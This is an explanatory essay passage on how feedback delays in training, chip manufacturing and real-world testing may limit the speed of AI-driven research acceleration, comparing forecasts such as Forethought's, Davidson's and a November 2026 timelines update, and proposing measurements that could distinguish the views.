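Suppose a process has two parts that use equal resources, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other. The whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. The researchers expect AI to help most in work where improvements take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least in work where they take many, such as designing a new type of network. Slow feedback may therefore determine which parts limit overall progress. A fast loop could exhaust the easy gains within months and then stall until somebody improves the slow parts.

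### Software, chips and chip factories

AI can also help to build better successors by providing more computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops with very different time lags. Its probabilities, which it calls very rough, are for each loop acting alone and leave out human obstacles such as regulation:

| Loop | What must happen before an improvement helps | Time lag | Chance that progress accelerates |
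|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Train a new model | About 3 months, less for fine-tuning | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Bring the design into factories and make a stock of chips | Many months | About 65% |
| Chip production | Build new factories | Years | About 80% |

Feedback loops that run through physical production are slower than software loops but more likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything a factory needs, including more robots, then doubling the robots roughly doubles what they can build. Software progress might not accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Slow physical feedback could therefore delay explosive growth that software alone might never produce.

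The three-month lag for software covers training but not any wait for evidence from users. If training needed such evidence, the software loop would lose some of its advantage. The chip loop already includes physical testing, because engineers have to make and test a new process before they know whether it works. AI might shorten both lags by speeding up training and finding faster ways to build factories.

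If a factory takes two years to build, software can go through eight three-month rounds before the first new factory opens, and a software explosion might be over by then. In a scenario that Forethought calls "bumpy", software becomes about 1,000 times as efficient and then slows down, and the chip loops start slowly afterwards. The time needed to build and test physical things would then determine the pace, though it hardly affected the first burst.

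### What forecasters assume about delay

Davidson writes in his essay on data that he would be surprised if data limits made the software explosion take more than twice as long, though he doesn't give a date. He accepts that AI will have to produce better training data than people can supply, and that it will at first understand its own inventions poorly. He argues that these problems lengthen every step by a similar proportion, so each step is still shorter than the one before.

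In Solomonoff's example, making every doubling take 50% longer would postpone infinite speed from four years to six. A fixed three-month wait in every round would instead prevent any round from becoming shorter than three months. Davidson's argument is therefore sound for delays that shrink as the rest of the work speeds up, but not for a wait that stays the same. His case against fixed waits has to depend on his other claim, that AI companies can get nearly all the results they need from their own research.

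Reed disagrees about what that research could produce. He thinks building a more general successor partly depends on real-world experience, so the time it takes to collect that experience should count toward the generation time.

The most prominent recent forecast is much faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

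Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had put the chance of a speedup that large from AI alone by November at less than 4%.

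They use several methods, which give different dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of their main model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

A forecast that extends a recent trend already accounts for today's delays, because the recent progress happened despite them. It could still mislead if those delays stayed the same length while everything else sped up. A three-month wait takes up an eighth of a two-year cycle but half of a six-month one.

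The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. An August 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier, and the November update moved them much earlier. According to the August update, the original version of the model based its date for automated coding on METR's coding time horizons. Those time horizons come mostly from tasks that a computer can score, so they are better evidence about work with fast feedback than about work with slow feedback.

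In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) criticises the link between the two parts of the November forecast. Tadepalli says the group's model treats the step from superhuman researcher to superhuman expert in everything as just another milestone in AI research. Many people who expect slower progress dispute this because they think the step depends on collecting data outside AI research. METR's report on Anthropic covers only the automation of AI research, so it can't settle the disagreement. Tadepalli finds this data bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have shown that it exists.

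If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in the middle of 2027, only two three-month model generations would fit into the rest of the year, or one if each included a further 90-day wait. To surpass the best experts in nearly every field by December, AI would need enormous gains per generation, much shorter generations, or an ability to learn most other jobs without a new model. None of these is impossible, since fine-tuning takes far less than three months. But much more has to go right for AI to surpass those experts by December than for a superhuman researcher to arrive by mid-2027.

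### Research ability, proven reliability and economic effect

The delays that most affect how quickly AI gets better at research are those inside the AI company. They come mainly from training large models and checking that gains found in small models hold up in large ones, which currently takes months. It takes years to learn whether a drug works or whether a chatbot harms its users, but those results have little bearing on how to train the next research agent, so the wait for them is a weak reason to expect research to remain slow. The months of delay inside the company are a good reason to doubt that AI could go from human level to far beyond it in days.

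Proving reliability is different because people can't avoid the wait. Suppose a system needs a year of use before anyone can trust it with important work. With three-month rounds, the newest model that has completed its year is four generations old. With one-month rounds, it is 12 generations old. In the example with the squared rule, the newest system after 15 months has a capability of 3.3 million, while the newest one with a full year's record has a capability of 2. The wait is still a year, but the systems people can trust have gone from being close to the best AI to being far behind it.

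A hospital or an airline could keep using the old, proven system, but it would then have to withstand competition from others that used newer ones. Ord adds that bigger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does.

In some kinds of work, but not others, AI would probably have economic effects before it is proven reliable. Companies can use a new model immediately where mistakes do little harm or a person can check the output. They may wait if mistakes could do serious harm and would take a long time to discover. Davidson's guess of a year to automate most work in competitive industries depends on how many companies decide they can't wait.

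Slow adoption could also slow research indirectly, because revenue helps pay for the chips and data used to build the next model. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if progress still depends on more computing power, even minor obstacles to using AI will slow the growth of revenue and therefore of computing power. A company whose agents nobody trusts with valuable work might run short of money for its next training run. This effect may take years to appear, because outside investors fund much of AI companies' spending, and research can continue as long as those investors expect revenue to come.

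### Measurements that would separate the views

Ord shows that a measure of AI capability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on for ever, without reaching infinity at any date. Many people would take the first three months as evidence that it was heading for infinity. In his more general models, we cannot tell from growth measured over a limited period whether a singularity lies ahead.

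Measures of reliability can mislead in the opposite way. When a system stops failing, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100%. Ord says METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, but it might still be poor at learning new jobs.

Generation time itself would be more informative. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report it, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it learns from automatically checked tasks. The figure would be most useful if companies separately reported the time spent on computing, on testing, and on waiting for results from real-world use. If computing and testing got faster while the wait stayed the same, slow feedback would be becoming the main limit. If companies stopped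 waiting and each new model still improved as much as before, the argument that research needs slow feedback would be much weaker.

Companies could also estimate Burtsev's χ by recording how many improvements from small experiments still help in the next full-size model. If they also recorded when each serious fault entered a system and when somebody found it, they could see how much evidence they would lose by waiting less.

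To estimate how close the loop is to accelerating by itself, researchers need to know how much more productive each new model makes AI research. Staff surveys measure this poorly, so Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomised trial that gives some researchers a more capable model than others. They also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

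None of these figures would show whether broad ability keeps up with research ability. To find out, testers would have to give successive models the same slow, unfamiliar jobs, such as running a small business for six months, without training them for those jobs. If each generation did much better than the last, by about as much as it improved at AI research, Lifland and colleagues would have good reason to treat general expertise as one more milestone. If research scores rose quickly while results on these jobs hardly changed, Reed's position would look stronger.
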